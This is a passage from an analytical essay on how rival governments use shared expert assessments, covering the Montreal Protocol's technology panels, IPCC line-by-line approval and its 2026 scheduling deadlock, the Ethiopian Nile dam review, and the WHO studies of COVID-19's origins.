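| March 1988 | Measured losses in the north; chlorine the main cause of the hole | DuPont decided to stop production |
| June 1990 | Industrial countries could give up almost all CFC uses by 2000 | Agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000 |
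| November 1992 | Losses in spring and summer as well as winter; substitution ahead of schedule | Agreed in Copenhagen to end it by 1996 |

The later scientific assessments gave negotiators something close to a common threshold. Scientists added up the chlorine and bromine that human activity had put into the stratosphere, weighting each by how much ozone it destroys. They could then plot this total over time for each proposed set of controls and show when it would fall back below a chosen level.

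### Engineers from competing firms

The firms that cleaned circuit boards, unlike atmospheric scientists, could tell governments whether the work could be done without CFC-113. But a firm that tells its regulator it needs ten more years has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

To advise its members, the Montreal Protocol set up expert panels, including one on technology that later merged with one on economics. The technology and economics panels worked quite differently from the scientific ones. The National Research Council describes confidential working groups of senior engineers from firms with the same problem, such as how to make insulating foam with less CFC. They worked fast and informally, without peer review. The organisers relied on members with similar expertise and opposing interests to catch each other's self-serving claims. The groups nearly always reached consensus, and they printed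 the dissenting view when they didn't.

If an electronics maker claims that only CFC-113 will clean its circuit boards, two kinds of company know enough to contradict it and have a reason to do so. A competitor that has already switched would want everyone to bear the same cost, and a company that sells a replacement would want the business. In January 1988, AT&T announced that a solvent derived from citrus fruit could replace CFC-113 in much of its electronics work. Once a large user had shown this, others would have found it hard to tell a panel that it was impossible.

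Parson argues that the panels drew out private knowledge that governments could not have obtained otherwise. Each finding about what was feasible let governments tighten the controls, which made firms work harder on alternatives, and the next panel could then report that more was feasible. The first technology panel found in 1989 that industrial countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, and governments went slightly further in London the following year.

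Firms joined the panels partly because they had already lost the argument about whether to act. With a binding treaty in place, an engineer who needed to get rid of CFCs could spend a few weeks with the people best able to help. Firms also learned early which way the rules and their competitors were moving, and those that stayed away left their rivals to judge which uses were essential. These incentives are stronger than the one in the disclosure argument, in which firms reveal good news only to avoid looking bad. The panels could also keep each firm's recipes private while reporting that an industry could manage without CFCs by a certain date.

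The method is weak when every participating firm would rather keep using a chemical, because none of them gains by correcting the others. Confidentiality makes this worse, since outsiders cannot check what the firms said. This may partly explain why farm users of the fumigant methyl bromide resisted giving it up for so long. In 2007 the National Research Council still listed methyl bromide among the few unresolved ozone problems, although it judged the technology panels a conspicuous success overall.

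### Did the producers simply expect to profit?

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), attribute DuPont's behaviour to its commercial strategy. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily. An international ban would create the market, and DuPont had the research staff to win a large share of it. The ban would also stop foreign competitors from selling cheap CFCs to DuPont's customers.

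The profit motive explains well why DuPont preferred an international treaty to American rules, and why it did not fight for CFCs once their end looked likely. It explains the timing less well. DuPont had been the largest producer all along, yet it shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, and in early March 1988 it was still refusing senators who asked it to give up CFCs. A company that wanted a ban for profit would have had little reason to refuse.

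The substitutes also replaced only part of the old business. *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1994*, a report by AFEAS, the industry body that continued the pooled reporting, puts the output of two new substitutes, R134a and R141b, at about 132,000 tonnes in 1994. In 1984 the companies had made 694,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The comparison is rough, since other substitutes were in use and the new chemicals sold at higher prices. But many customers used less gas or switched to something that CFC makers did not sell, as AT&T did. The users who staffed most of the technology panels faced costs, so producers' hopes of profit can't explain why those users helped.

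The profit explanation also depends on the assessments. Substitutes were a good investment only if governments were going to restrict CFCs, which became much more likely after 1985 and again after March 1988. The assessments probably influenced producers largely by changing what they expected to be profitable. The relative importance of each cause is uncertain, and the National Academies committee that wrote the 2007 study considers it virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on decisions from economic and political influences.

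### Trade restrictions and payments

No assessment could stop a country from staying outside the treaty and selling CFCs to everyone else. The protocol therefore forbade members to import CFCs from non-members, and later to import products that contained them, such as refrigerators. It also took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption.

The race-or-restrain example shows why the trade restrictions were powerful. In that example, racing was worth 4 more to a state than restraint, apart from the danger. If a state that races while its rival restrains also loses 5 in trade, it does better to restrain even if it thinks there is no danger. If both race, neither loses trade and both keep racing, so the restrictions work only once enough countries have joined. Trade restrictions can therefore hold together a treaty whose members disagree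 about the science, but somebody first has to persuade enough governments to create the treaty.

The scientific assessments could not settle who should pay for the switch away from CFCs. China and India used few CFCs per person but expected to need far more refrigerators. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and now owned the patents on the substitutes. To ease this dispute, the original treaty gave poorer states ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, richer states agreed to pay the added cost of switching through a new fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

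The protocol also changed who reported the data. In the late 1970s, UNEP had asked governments for their CFC output and published their answers alongside the companies' totals. Under the protocol, every member must report its production, imports and exports of each controlled substance. Poorer states had to stop making CFCs by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 fell almost to zero.

Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia* compares reported production with emissions that scientists calculated from measurements of the air. The two did not agree, and the calculated emissions had risen after 2012. According to Cooling Post, a trade news site, investigators later traced much of the increase to illegal manufacture and use in the Chinese insulation industry. By 2019, emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

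## Climate reports approved line by line by governments

Unlike the data on CFC production, the evidence on climate change is mostly public, but governments still dispute how to describe it. At meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they must agree on every sentence of a report's summary before the panel publishes it. Records of those meetings show what rivals argue about when none of them is hiding much data.

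The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation*, an early draft by the political scientist Zuhad Hai (2021), explains that governments wanted the panel because scientists had been raising the alarm at United Nations conferences with little government involvement, and powerful states, above all the United States, wanted to regain control. Hundreds of unpaid experts write the reports, but the panel is not independent of the rivals. Its 195 member governments elect its leading scientists and approve the part of each report that people are most likely to read. Some later panels on AI have borrowed from this design.

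### From draft to approved text

The panel does no research of its own. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), authors work mainly from published, peer-reviewed studies, and can use unpublished material only if reviewers have access to it. A government therefore can't win an argument by citing secret data. Governments report their own emissions, so they still hold some of the data, but anyone can examine most of the evidence about warming and its effects.

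Governments agree on a report's outline and timetable and nominate experts. A board of elected scientists then chooses the authors. Outside experts review the first draft of the chapters, then governments and experts review the second. The authors also draft a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing, then send delegates to a meeting that approves it line by line, by consensus. The authors attend to make sure every sentence is consistent with the chapters.

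Delegates accept the chapters as a whole rather than line by line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. Apart from minor edits, authors can then change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary. The panel calls these changes "tricklebacks". One item in the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022) replaces the year 2010 with 2008 in a footnote.

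According to IPCC (2024), line-by-line approval makes the summary clearer, and endorsement by governments supports a report's authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary as a rival's propaganda. It also knows that the other governments have agreed to the same sentences, so approval makes the findings close to common knowledge. In 1990 the panel was uncertain whether human activity was warming the planet. In 2021 its members, including Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, approved a summary that called human influence "unequivocal".

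Approving a report does not oblige a government to use it. Civillini (2024), in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*, reports that Saudi Arabia and some other countries rich in fossil fuels have opposed strong recognition of the panel's reports in climate negotiations. A government can also leave the panel, as the United States, its biggest funder, did in January 2026, less than four years after helping to approve the most recent report on how to cut emissions.

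### The missing phase-out

The meeting on that report, in March and April 2022, shows how approval by consensus can delay and lengthen a summary. The underlying report ran to 3,675 pages. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21 March* (2022), delegates had approved only 3% of the summary halfway through the scheduled time, and they finished two and a half days late. The summary grew from 41 pages to 63, according to Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes*.

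*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) traces what happened to the phrase "the phase-out of fossil fuels", which appeared in a draft of the summary. In written comments, China proposed phasing down coal power that lacks carbon capture and phasing out inefficient fuel subsidies. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the phrase. The published summary uses "phase-out" only once, about "emissions-intensive facilities".

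That mention probably survived from an argument about industrial policy. China wanted to replace "phase-outs" with "low carbon technologies", while Germany and Mexico wanted to keep the word. Jamaica pointed out that the underlying chapter used only "phase-out", and the authors then suggested "socially inclusive phase-out plans". For fossil fuels, the summary instead calls for a substantial reduction in overall use. Saudi Arabia had promoted carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it, and the summary gives it much more space than earlier drafts did.

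The authors do have some power. When India proposed saying that cleaner industrial processes would bring "substantial cost decreases" for consumers, the authors replied that this did not follow from their assessment, and the meeting settled on "minimal cost increases". But the rule that the summary must match the chapters works better against false additions than against omissions, because a summary can leave out an important finding and still be consistent with the report.

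The omission of the phrase soon proved useful to the president of the 2023 climate summit, from the United Arab Emirates. In remarks reported that December, he said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5°C. A spokesperson later said he had simply been "quoting the science". The summit still agreed, for the first time, to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels", and Civillini credits the panel's reports with a prominent role in the review of progress that led to this agreement.

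Some disputes in 2022 had little to do with how serious the danger was. One draft figure showed that developing countries would need four to seven times more finance a year for cutting emissions than they were getting. The United States objected to the figure's division between developed and developing countries, and China insisted on keeping it. Delegates eventually deleted the figure from the summary, but it remains in the full report. India, with China's support, also complained that the summary paid too little attention to emissions before 1990.

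A government's objection to a report can be scientifically sound and also serve that country's interests. India asked for a table of the assumptions behind the panel's scenarios and a statement of how far they took fairness into account. Third World Network reports that Saudi Arabia, China, Bolivia and Brazil supported listing the assumptions. Readers need to know what the scenarios assume, and a country that developed late would also benefit if readers noticed which assumptions favoured rich countries.

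### Who sides with whom

Hai's published study tests how common such disputes are, starting from two kinds of conflict. Large polluters might want weaker statements of the danger than vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh do, because weaker statements imply smaller emissions cuts. Large polluters might also disagree with each other about who should make the cuts. Countries that industrialised early, such as Britain and the United States, point to fast-growing emissions in China and India, which in turn point to the early industrialisers' past emissions.

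The study covers six summaries that governments approved between 2013 and 2022, one from each of the panel's three working groups in each of two assessment rounds. Hai matched the 574 statements in the summaries with *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*'s accounts of the debates. The study counts a country as opposing the draft wording if it asked for a change, and as supporting the wording if it resisted the change.

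In one case, India and Saudi Arabia proposed a change that New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland opposed. India and Saudi Arabia score 100 as a pair because they agreed, as does each of the six pairs among the other four countries. The eight pairs with one country from each side score −100. A pair scores 0 if either country took no part. The study's 86 countries form 3,655 pairs, and because most pairs score 0 on most statements, the average score is only 0.07.

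Hai then used an ideal-point model, which places every country and every draft statement on a single line, at the positions that best fit what each country did. The model assumes that a country defends wording close to its own position, tries to change wording far from it, and stays silent about wording in between. To give the line a scale, Hai fixed Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1. Countries that rarely speak, often because their delegations are small, end up near the middle, so the positions reflect what governments argued for and may differ from what they believed.

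The United States and other early industrialisers are towards one end of the line, and India and other large emerging economies are towards the other. If the main dispute were between polluters and the countries most at risk, the United States and India should be close together. Hai compared these positions with each country's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2013 and with its voting record in the United Nations General Assembly, which indicates how far it supports a US-led international order.

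Positions on the US-led order explain 48% of the variation that emissions leave unexplained, and emissions explain 13% of the variation that those positions leave unexplained. Hai takes this as evidence that governments argue mainly about how to divide the burden. That is plausible, but voting at the United Nations also reflects wealth, colonial history and a country's place in the international system, so the 48% cannot all be attributed to disputes over the burden.

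### More certainty, different arguments

Hai also argues that large polluters disagree with each other more over firmly established science than over uncertain science. Suppose, for example, that two large polluters expect to share equally whatever cut in emissions the science supports, and the evidence allows anything from 20 to 60 units. Settling on 20 instead of 60 would save each of them 20 units, while arguing over which is more to blame might shift only 5 units from one to the other. Both therefore do better by dropping that argument and pressing for the low figure. Once the evidence firmly supports 60, they can no longer gain by pressing for less, so they argue over the 5 units.

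To test this, Hai used the confidence or likelihood ratings that the panel gives almost all its statements, and converted them to a scale from 1 (most certain) to 4 (least certain). On average, each standard deviation of distance between two countries' United Nations positions lowers their agreement score by 0.21. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely countries are spread.) Over 574 statements, that amounts to about one extra disagreement. The effect at each level of certainty follows from the study's coefficients:

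| Panel's confidence in the statement | Change in agreement per standard deviation of distance |
|---|---|
| Very high | −0.242 |
| High | −0.213 |
| Medium | −0.184 |
| Low or very low | −0.155 |

Countries that vote differently at the United Nations also disagree more at the panel. This holds at every level of certainty, but the effect is about a third smaller for the least certain statements. Hai describes the coefficient for this difference as negative, but the results table lists it as positive, at 0.029 with a standard error of 0.014. A positive sign means that uncertainty offsets part of the drop in agreement, which fits the article's conclusion and its other figures.

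The effect is small. Going from the most to the least certain statement raises the predicted score by 0.37 for two countries at opposite extremes of United Nations voting, and that estimate is noisy. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22. A rise of 0.37 would mean they agreed on two more statements, or stopped arguing about two of the 22. The score would rise either way, so rivals may be siding with each other over uncertain science, as Hai suggests, or may just be less interested in arguing about it.

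The test also covers pairs of countries of every size, so it does not isolate large polluters. Hai's theory also predicts that uncertainty increases conflict between large and small polluters, but Hai detects no such effect. Hai calls the evidence for the theory mixed and the uncertainty result only suggestive.

Hai suggests that disputes over the burden now dominate because climate science has become so certain over thirty years. All six summaries date from after most of that change, so the study can't show whether governments argued differently in 1990. Finding out would require coding the early meetings in the same way.

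Even so, the findings count against a simple reading of Haas, in which expert communities bring states together as the experts reach consensus. Growing certainty helped settle whether humans are warming the planet, but it did not end the dispute, because governments could accept that answer and still disagree about whose emissions to emphasise. The treaty models predict something similar when countries learn who will gain from an agreement. But in those models ignorance helps countries cooperate, whereas in Hai's account rivals may use uncertainty to agree on a weak statement that lets them all do less.

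In Hai's study, states share the same uncertainty about the climate, and Hai explicitly assumes that none holds private information. Opening every government's files would therefore not remove this kind of disagreement. Doing so would have helped more in the test-ban talks, where the Soviet delegation suspected that the Americans were choosing which data to share.

### What the reports contributed to Paris

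In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) credits the panel's findings with contributing to the 1.5°C goal. The panel had completed a full assessment in 2014, so the negotiators could work from an agreed account of the danger.

The panel's report on 1.5°C can't have been the reason for that goal, because governments chose the number before the Paris conference requested the report, and they approved its summary only in October 2018. The report concluded that the goal was still possible but would require "unprecedented" changes in all aspects of society. Earlier reports may have persuaded governments that 2°C was too dangerous, but 1.5°C was a political target, not a measured threshold like the one in the Magdeburg game.

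In the 2021 draft, Hai argued that disagreement among scientists about whether the Paris goals were achievable made those goals easier to adopt. The draft also reported that pairs of countries that compromised on the panel's wording became more likely to agree in later climate negotiations, though the effect faded. The published article does not include that test and says only that uncertainty may have helped. It warns that countries can agree on wording without agreeing on policy, since a compromise on weak science can lead to a weak treaty or to none.

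The Paris Agreement is weak in this sense because it lets each country decide its own contribution and has no formal sanctions for those that do too little. Governments could therefore agree on an aim without first settling who should pay, the question the panel's reports are least able to answer. Voluntary pledges probably did more than any finding to bring so many rivals into one agreement.

The pledges have also proved too small. The panel's 2022 report projected median warming of 3.2°C by 2100 unless governments strengthened their policies. The Magdeburg groups that faced an uncertain threshold also fell short, but they did not have the dispute over fair shares that has dominated the panel's meetings.

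### A dispute about dates

Governments can delay the assessment of public evidence, even though they cannot withhold the evidence itself. The panel's members must agree on when each report will appear, which usually takes minutes. Scientists leading the next assessment proposed completing its three main reports by September 2028, two months before a climate summit where governments are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement. By October 2026, members had failed six times to agree on a timetable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

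European countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries want the reports in time for the summit. At the October meeting, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and several others supported publishing the second and third reports, on the effects of warming and ways to limit it, in 2029. If these arrive after the summit, negotiators there will have to rely on assessments from 2021 and 2022, which predate 2024, the first year in which global temperatures averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

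Supporters of an early date accuse oil producers of stalling. Russia denies this and says that tying the reports to negotiations threatens the panel's independence. Supporters of more time also argue that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish research quickly or to take leave for unpaid work. Kenya, which emits little, has made this argument too, so it is more than a pretext. Salience conflicts with legitimacy in this dispute, because a report that misses the summit is less useful to negotiators, but one that leaves out scientists from poorer countries may look unfair to their governments.

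Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, which would address much of the concern about workload. On 4 December 2026 governments approved a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the timetable (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). Their next scheduled session is in Singapore in March 2027.

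## The Nile dam and the origins of COVID-19, where one party held the data

Most of the evidence that governments argue about at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is open to anyone. Egypt and Sudan lacked this access when they wanted to know how a new Ethiopian dam would affect the Nile, because Ethiopia controlled the site and the engineering files. China likewise controlled the hospitals, markets and laboratories of Wuhan when the World Health Organization (WHO) looked for the origins of COVID-19 there. Ethiopia and China both let outside experts in and gave them part of what they needed.

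The Nile experts were studying harm that governments could still prevent. The team in Wuhan was looking for the cause of a disaster that had already killed millions, so its findings could bring blame on the government that held the records.

### Ten experts and a dam already under way

The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam stands on the Blue Nile, near Ethiopia's border with Sudan. Most of the water that reaches Egypt comes from Ethiopia, and Egypt has very little other fresh water. Ethiopia began construction in April 2011 and a month later proposed that a panel of experts review the project. The panel did not meet until May 2012, a delay that Horn Affairs (2014), a website sympathetic to Ethiopia's case, blames on Egypt. The panel was meant to review Ethiopia's documents and build trust, and it had no power to stop construction.

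Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan each appointed two members of the panel and jointly chose four from other countries, so the rivals' own appointees outnumbered the outsiders. According to Ethiopia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2013), the panel met six times, visited the site four times and produced a single report that all ten members signed.

Ethiopia supplied many of the design documents but withheld others. *GERD Panel of Experts Report*, by International Rivers, a group that campaigns against large dams, summarises a leaked copy of the panel's findings. It lists among the missing documents the cost-benefit analyses and the geotechnical assessments, which describe the rock and soil that a dam will rest on. Without the geotechnical assessments, the panel could not be sure that the main dam was safe from sliding on its foundations, and it asked for an answer as a matter of the highest priority.

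The dam's downstream effects were hard to assess mainly because nobody had done the necessary studies. The panel called the hydrological study "very basic". It covered only the dam site, ignored other dams that Ethiopia planned upstream and contained no flow records from further down the river. The environmental study dealt only with the area above the dam. Ethiopia had not examined how climate change would affect the project or how much sediment would settle in the reservoir. The panel also could not reconcile the figures for water passing between the new dam and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. Full access to Ethiopia's files would not have filled these gaps. Egypt and Sudan probably held some of the missing records, since they measure the river on their own territory.

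The panel finished its report on 31 May 2013. Al-Monitor (2014), which obtained a copy, reported that the governments had kept it confidential. This let each government describe the report as it liked. Ethiopia's water ministry announced that the dam would benefit all three countries and do no significant harm downstream, according to Horn Affairs (2013). Egypt replied that the evidence behind this claim was out of date or lacked detail, Nature Asia reported.

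The leaked text supports Egypt on this point, because the panel found the downstream studies so thin that it had no basis for ruling out harm. International Rivers went further and called for a halt to construction, but its summary does not attribute that recommendation to the panel. *Experts Report on Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam* (Shinn, 2014) found several concerns in the report but no shocking surprises. *Ethiopian panel slams environmentalist NGO's report on dam project* (Lippincott) reports that Ethiopia's panel of experts rejected International Rivers' account altogether.

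Building continued throughout. Ethiopia began diverting the river a few days before the panel reported, when the project was about 21% complete, according to an official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Official: Dam will not significantly affect Egypt*. That September, Ethiopia said it accepted the report and urged Egypt and Sudan to do the same (Tekle, 2013, *Ethiopia urges Sudan and Egypt to implement panel's report on Nile dam*). Ethiopia gave up little by accepting the report, because the three governments had not agreed on conditions under which the work would slow.

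### The baseline

The panel recommended that the three countries jointly study the dam's effects across their borders. In 2014 they set up a committee to commission the work, and it chose two consultancies, BRL of France and Deltares of the Netherlands. Deltares withdrew in 2015, saying the conditions did not guarantee an independent, high-quality study, and another French firm, Artelia, took its place. In 2017 the consultants submitted a report on how they planned to proceed. Egypt accepted it but Ethiopia and Sudan did not, and the studies stopped.

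The main obstacle was the baseline, the flow of water from which the consultants would measure harm. Egypt wanted it to reflect its 1959 agreement with Sudan, which takes the river's average flow as 84 billion cubic metres a year, sets aside 10 for evaporation, and allocates 55.5 to Egypt and 18.5 to Sudan. Ethiopia was not a party to the agreement and receives no water under it. *The Grand Renaissance Dam and Prospects for Cooperation on the Eastern Nile* (2015) recounts that Sudan built dams in the 1960s to help it use its allocation. Sudan has generally used less than its full share, however, and the remainder has flowed on to Egypt.

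An example that combines the treaty's shares with some invented numbers shows what was at stake. Suppose that Sudan was using 14.5 billion cubic metres before the dam, which left 59.5 for Egypt. The dam evens out the river's flow over the year, so Sudan can irrigate more land and now uses its full 18.5. The new reservoir loses another 1.5 to evaporation. Egypt then receives 54, and whether the dam has harmed it depends on the baseline:

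| Baseline | Egypt's baseline amount | Change for Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| What Egypt received before the dam | 59.5 | −5.5 |
| Egypt's share under the 1959 agreement | 55.5 | −1.5 |
| Egypt's share if Ethiopia first gets 10 and the others keep their 1959 proportions | 48 | +6 |

Better hydrology would make the figure of 54 more reliable, but it can't show which row is right. If Ethiopia accepted the 1959 shares as the baseline, any water it used for its own farms would count as harm to its neighbours. Sudan had reason to object to the first row, which treats Sudan's use of its own allocation as damage to Egypt. Egypt could not accept the third without conceding that it was entitled to less water. The governments had failed to agree on how to divide the river, and by asking engineers to choose a baseline, they were asking them to decide that division.

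The consultants could have avoided the choice by reporting only how much water each country would receive under various rules for running the dam. The source-receptor table for acid rain had likewise left open who should pay. But the governments had agreed to avoid "significant harm", and someone would eventually have had to define it.

### Filling the reservoir without an agreement

In March 2015, while the joint studies were still at an early stage, the leaders of Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration in which Ethiopia promised to carry out the panel's recommendations on the safety of the dam. This promise is the clearest sign of the panel's influence, and it concerned the one danger that all three countries shared. A collapse would have flooded Sudan and destroyed Ethiopia's largest investment. The leaders also agreed to use the studies' results to set rules for filling the reservoir,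 but the declaration did not require Ethiopia to stop building in the meantime.

Talks on filling and operating the dam moved to Washington in late 2019, with the United States and the World Bank taking part. Egypt initialled the resulting draft in February 2020, but Ethiopia did not attend the final meeting. The hardest issue was how much water Ethiopia would have to release during a long drought. Ethiopia saw fixed releases as amounting to a permanent water allocation, so this repeated the baseline dispute. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in July 2020. Talks under the African Union failed in 2021, and a further round ended without agreement in December 2023.

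Ethiopia inaugurated the dam on 9 September 2025, although there was still no agreement on how to run it. Egypt protested to the United Nations Security Council the same day. When floods hit parts of Sudan and Egypt that autumn, Egypt blamed careless releases from the dam, and Ethiopia denied the accusation. In January 2026 President Trump offered to restart American mediation, and Egypt welcomed the offer.

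Egypt and Sudan now rely less on Ethiopia for information about the dam than they did in 2012. Satellites can measure the reservoir's level, and gauges in Sudan can measure its outflow. But only Ethiopia knows in advance when it will open the gates, and Sudanese dam operators need that information to prepare. Good rains helped Ethiopia fill the reservoir without causing an acute shortage in Egypt, so nobody has yet seen how Ethiopia will run the dam in a long drought.

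### A joint study in Wuhan

In May 2020 WHO's member governments asked it to help identify the animal source of the new coronavirus and how it had reached people. That July, WHO and China agreed on terms of reference for short studies in Wuhan, followed by longer ones wherever the evidence led (WHO 2020). The terms excluded no hypothesis, but the list of short studies covered hospital records, death registers, stored blood, and the animals and suppliers of the city's markets, with no laboratory audits. China also had to approve the team's members.

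In an open letter reported by Health Policy Watch, critics asked for a mandate to carry out "a full scientific and forensic investigation". The team's role was closer to helping design studies and reviewing the results.

WHO convened the joint study of the origins of COVID-19 as a third party, but 17 of the team's 34 members came from China, the country whose records they were assessing. The other 17 came from other countries and international bodies, and each side had its own leader. The international members spent 28 days in Wuhan in early 2021, the first 14 of them in quarantine, and had to arrange every site visit in advance. Chinese researchers had already begun the studies and analysed the raw data. The joint report, WHO (2021), gives the methods and results "as presented by" those researchers, though the whole team agreed on the conclusions.

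The search for early cases shows why access to the raw data mattered. Chinese health institutions searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019, before the first known cases. They found 92 patients who might have had COVID-19, but further tests and reviews ruled out all of them. The team concluded that the virus had probably not been spreading much in Wuhan during those months. WHO's later advisers noted that the search had used a strict case definition, which included particular changes in the lungs, so it must have missed milder cases. An outsider with the records could have repeated the search using a looser definition.

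The team also asked for raw data on 174 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019. It received only a summary, according to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *China refused to provide WHO data on early COVID cases*. He wanted a line listing, a table with one row of anonymised details for each patient. The Chinese side reported that about 33% of the patients had a link to the Huanan seafood market, 23% to another market and 45% to no market. The team couldn't tell from those percentages whether someone in the last group had shared a flat or a bus with someone in the first, which was the kind of connection it was trying to find.

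China gives a very different account of its cooperation. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) describes China's conduct as "science-based, open, transparent and cooperative". At a briefing published in the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), Chinese officials emphasised the nearly two months of further joint work after the visit and the consensus it produced. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese half of the team, said that Chinese law did not let visitors copy or take away some of the data, but that both sides had examined them together in Wuhan.

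Some evidence supports this account. The joint report states that the Chinese side produced further data and analyses on request during the visit. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half of the team, told reporters that there were "many good reasons" for the difficulties with raw data (The Star, 2021). Privacy is a less convincing reason for withholding the line listing, since such tables normally leave out patients' names.

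### Rating the laboratory

The team rated four explanations for how the virus reached people, using a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely" that it described in its report as arbitrary. It rated transmission from the original animal host through another animal "likely to very likely", direct infection from the original host "possible to likely", infection through frozen food "possible", and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". It proposed further research on all except the laboratory accident.

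Most of the evidence about the laboratories came from their own reports of sound safety procedures, no staff illness resembling COVID-19 and no antibodies in workers' blood. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, but did not inspect its procedures or audit its records. In August 2021 Ben Embarek told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first opposed mentioning the possibility of a laboratory accident. He said they agreed to include it on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it.

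WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, distanced himself from the rating on the day the report appeared. He said the assessment had not been extensive enough and the possibility of a leak needed more investigation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Fourteen countries challenge WHO report on origins of Covid-19* (2021). Fourteen governments, including the United States and Britain, complained that the experts had lacked access to complete, original data and samples. In July WHO proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits. China rejected the plan and argued that the search should move to other countries.

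### An advisory group without raw data

Later that year, WHO set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, with 27 members who served in a personal capacity. China did not have to approve the group's conclusions. The group met 52 times and reported in June 2025. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group did not have original raw data from any source.

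WHO had asked China for about 500 genetic sequences of the virus from early patients, for details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and for staff health and safety records from the city's laboratories. China did not provide them, but it let its scientists present results. One survey of 32,479 animal samples found no trace of the virus, but the presentation left out how the researchers had chosen the animals and where the farms were. A published study of 43,850 blood samples given in Wuhan before the outbreak also found no antibodies to the virus.

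Chinese officials swabbed stalls, cages and drains at the Huanan market in January 2020, but foreign scientists did not obtain the genetic data from those swabs, some of the most useful evidence on the virus's origins, until 2023. In *Analysis and interpretation of metagenomic data from the Huanan market* (2023), they found genetic material from animals that the 2021 report had not listed among those tested at the market. Later work found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at stalls where swabs had also tested positive for it. The advisory group called this the most compelling evidence for a jump from animals to people, though it doesn't show that any of the animals were infected.

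The advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident because it had not seen the records it needed. In 2021 the joint team had called such an accident "extremely unlikely". The advisory group said that no evidence of one had emerged since then, only speculation. The two assessments differ mainly in how they treat missing records, since the joint team accepted the laboratories' assurances and the advisory group declined to judge without documents.

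Governments other than China also withheld information. WHO asked governments, including those of the United States and Germany, for the data behind intelligence reports on the origin of the virus, but had not received them by the time the group reported. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that Tedros confirmed neither WHO nor its advisers had seen those data. American agencies disagreed even with access to secret material. In 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection.

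The advisory group was divided too. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member made the same request and resigned. One of the listed authors objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. China's National Health Commission rejected part of the report and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The commission also stressed that the group had found no new evidence. Some Western critics, for different reasons, also complained that the report offered little new. IPS (2025) quotes one who thought it added almost nothing to what a few independent investigators had already found.

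### When an assessment can assign blame

A party that holds evidence of a future danger can benefit from sharing it, because it may frighten a rival into restraint. But if the evidence shows that the party caused a past disaster, sharing it can only bring demands for compensation, punishment and stricter controls. An AI company that holds the records of an accident involving its own system faces the same problem.

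This can keep even an innocent government quiet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government's leaders have not examined its laboratory files and think there is a 10% chance the files would show that it caused a disaster. If the government keeps the files closed, it loses 5 units from lasting suspicion. If it opens them, it loses nothing when they clear it and 100 units when they don't, an expected loss of 10. It therefore keeps them closed, even though it is 90% sure it did nothing wrong. It would open them only if it put the chance of guilt below 5%.

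The government could avoid this gamble by reading the files in secret and publishing them only if they were reassuring. If outsiders knew it had read them, its silence would point to guilt by the disclosure argument, but they don't know whether it has. A laboratory also can't easily prove that its records are complete, because a logbook that never recorded an accident may look the same as one that has lost a page. The government therefore has little reason to publish even reassuring files if it expects nobody to believe them.

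China's refusal to share laboratory records is weak evidence of a leak. According to WHO's advisers, a 2021 American intelligence assessment attributed China's conduct partly to its own uncertainty about where an investigation might lead and partly to frustration at foreign political pressure. Officials were also slow to release the market data, which favoured an origin in the wildlife trade. This suggests that they were not simply hiding a leak. An origin in the wildlife trade would have embarrassed the government too, because Chinese law prohibits selling wildlife in such markets.

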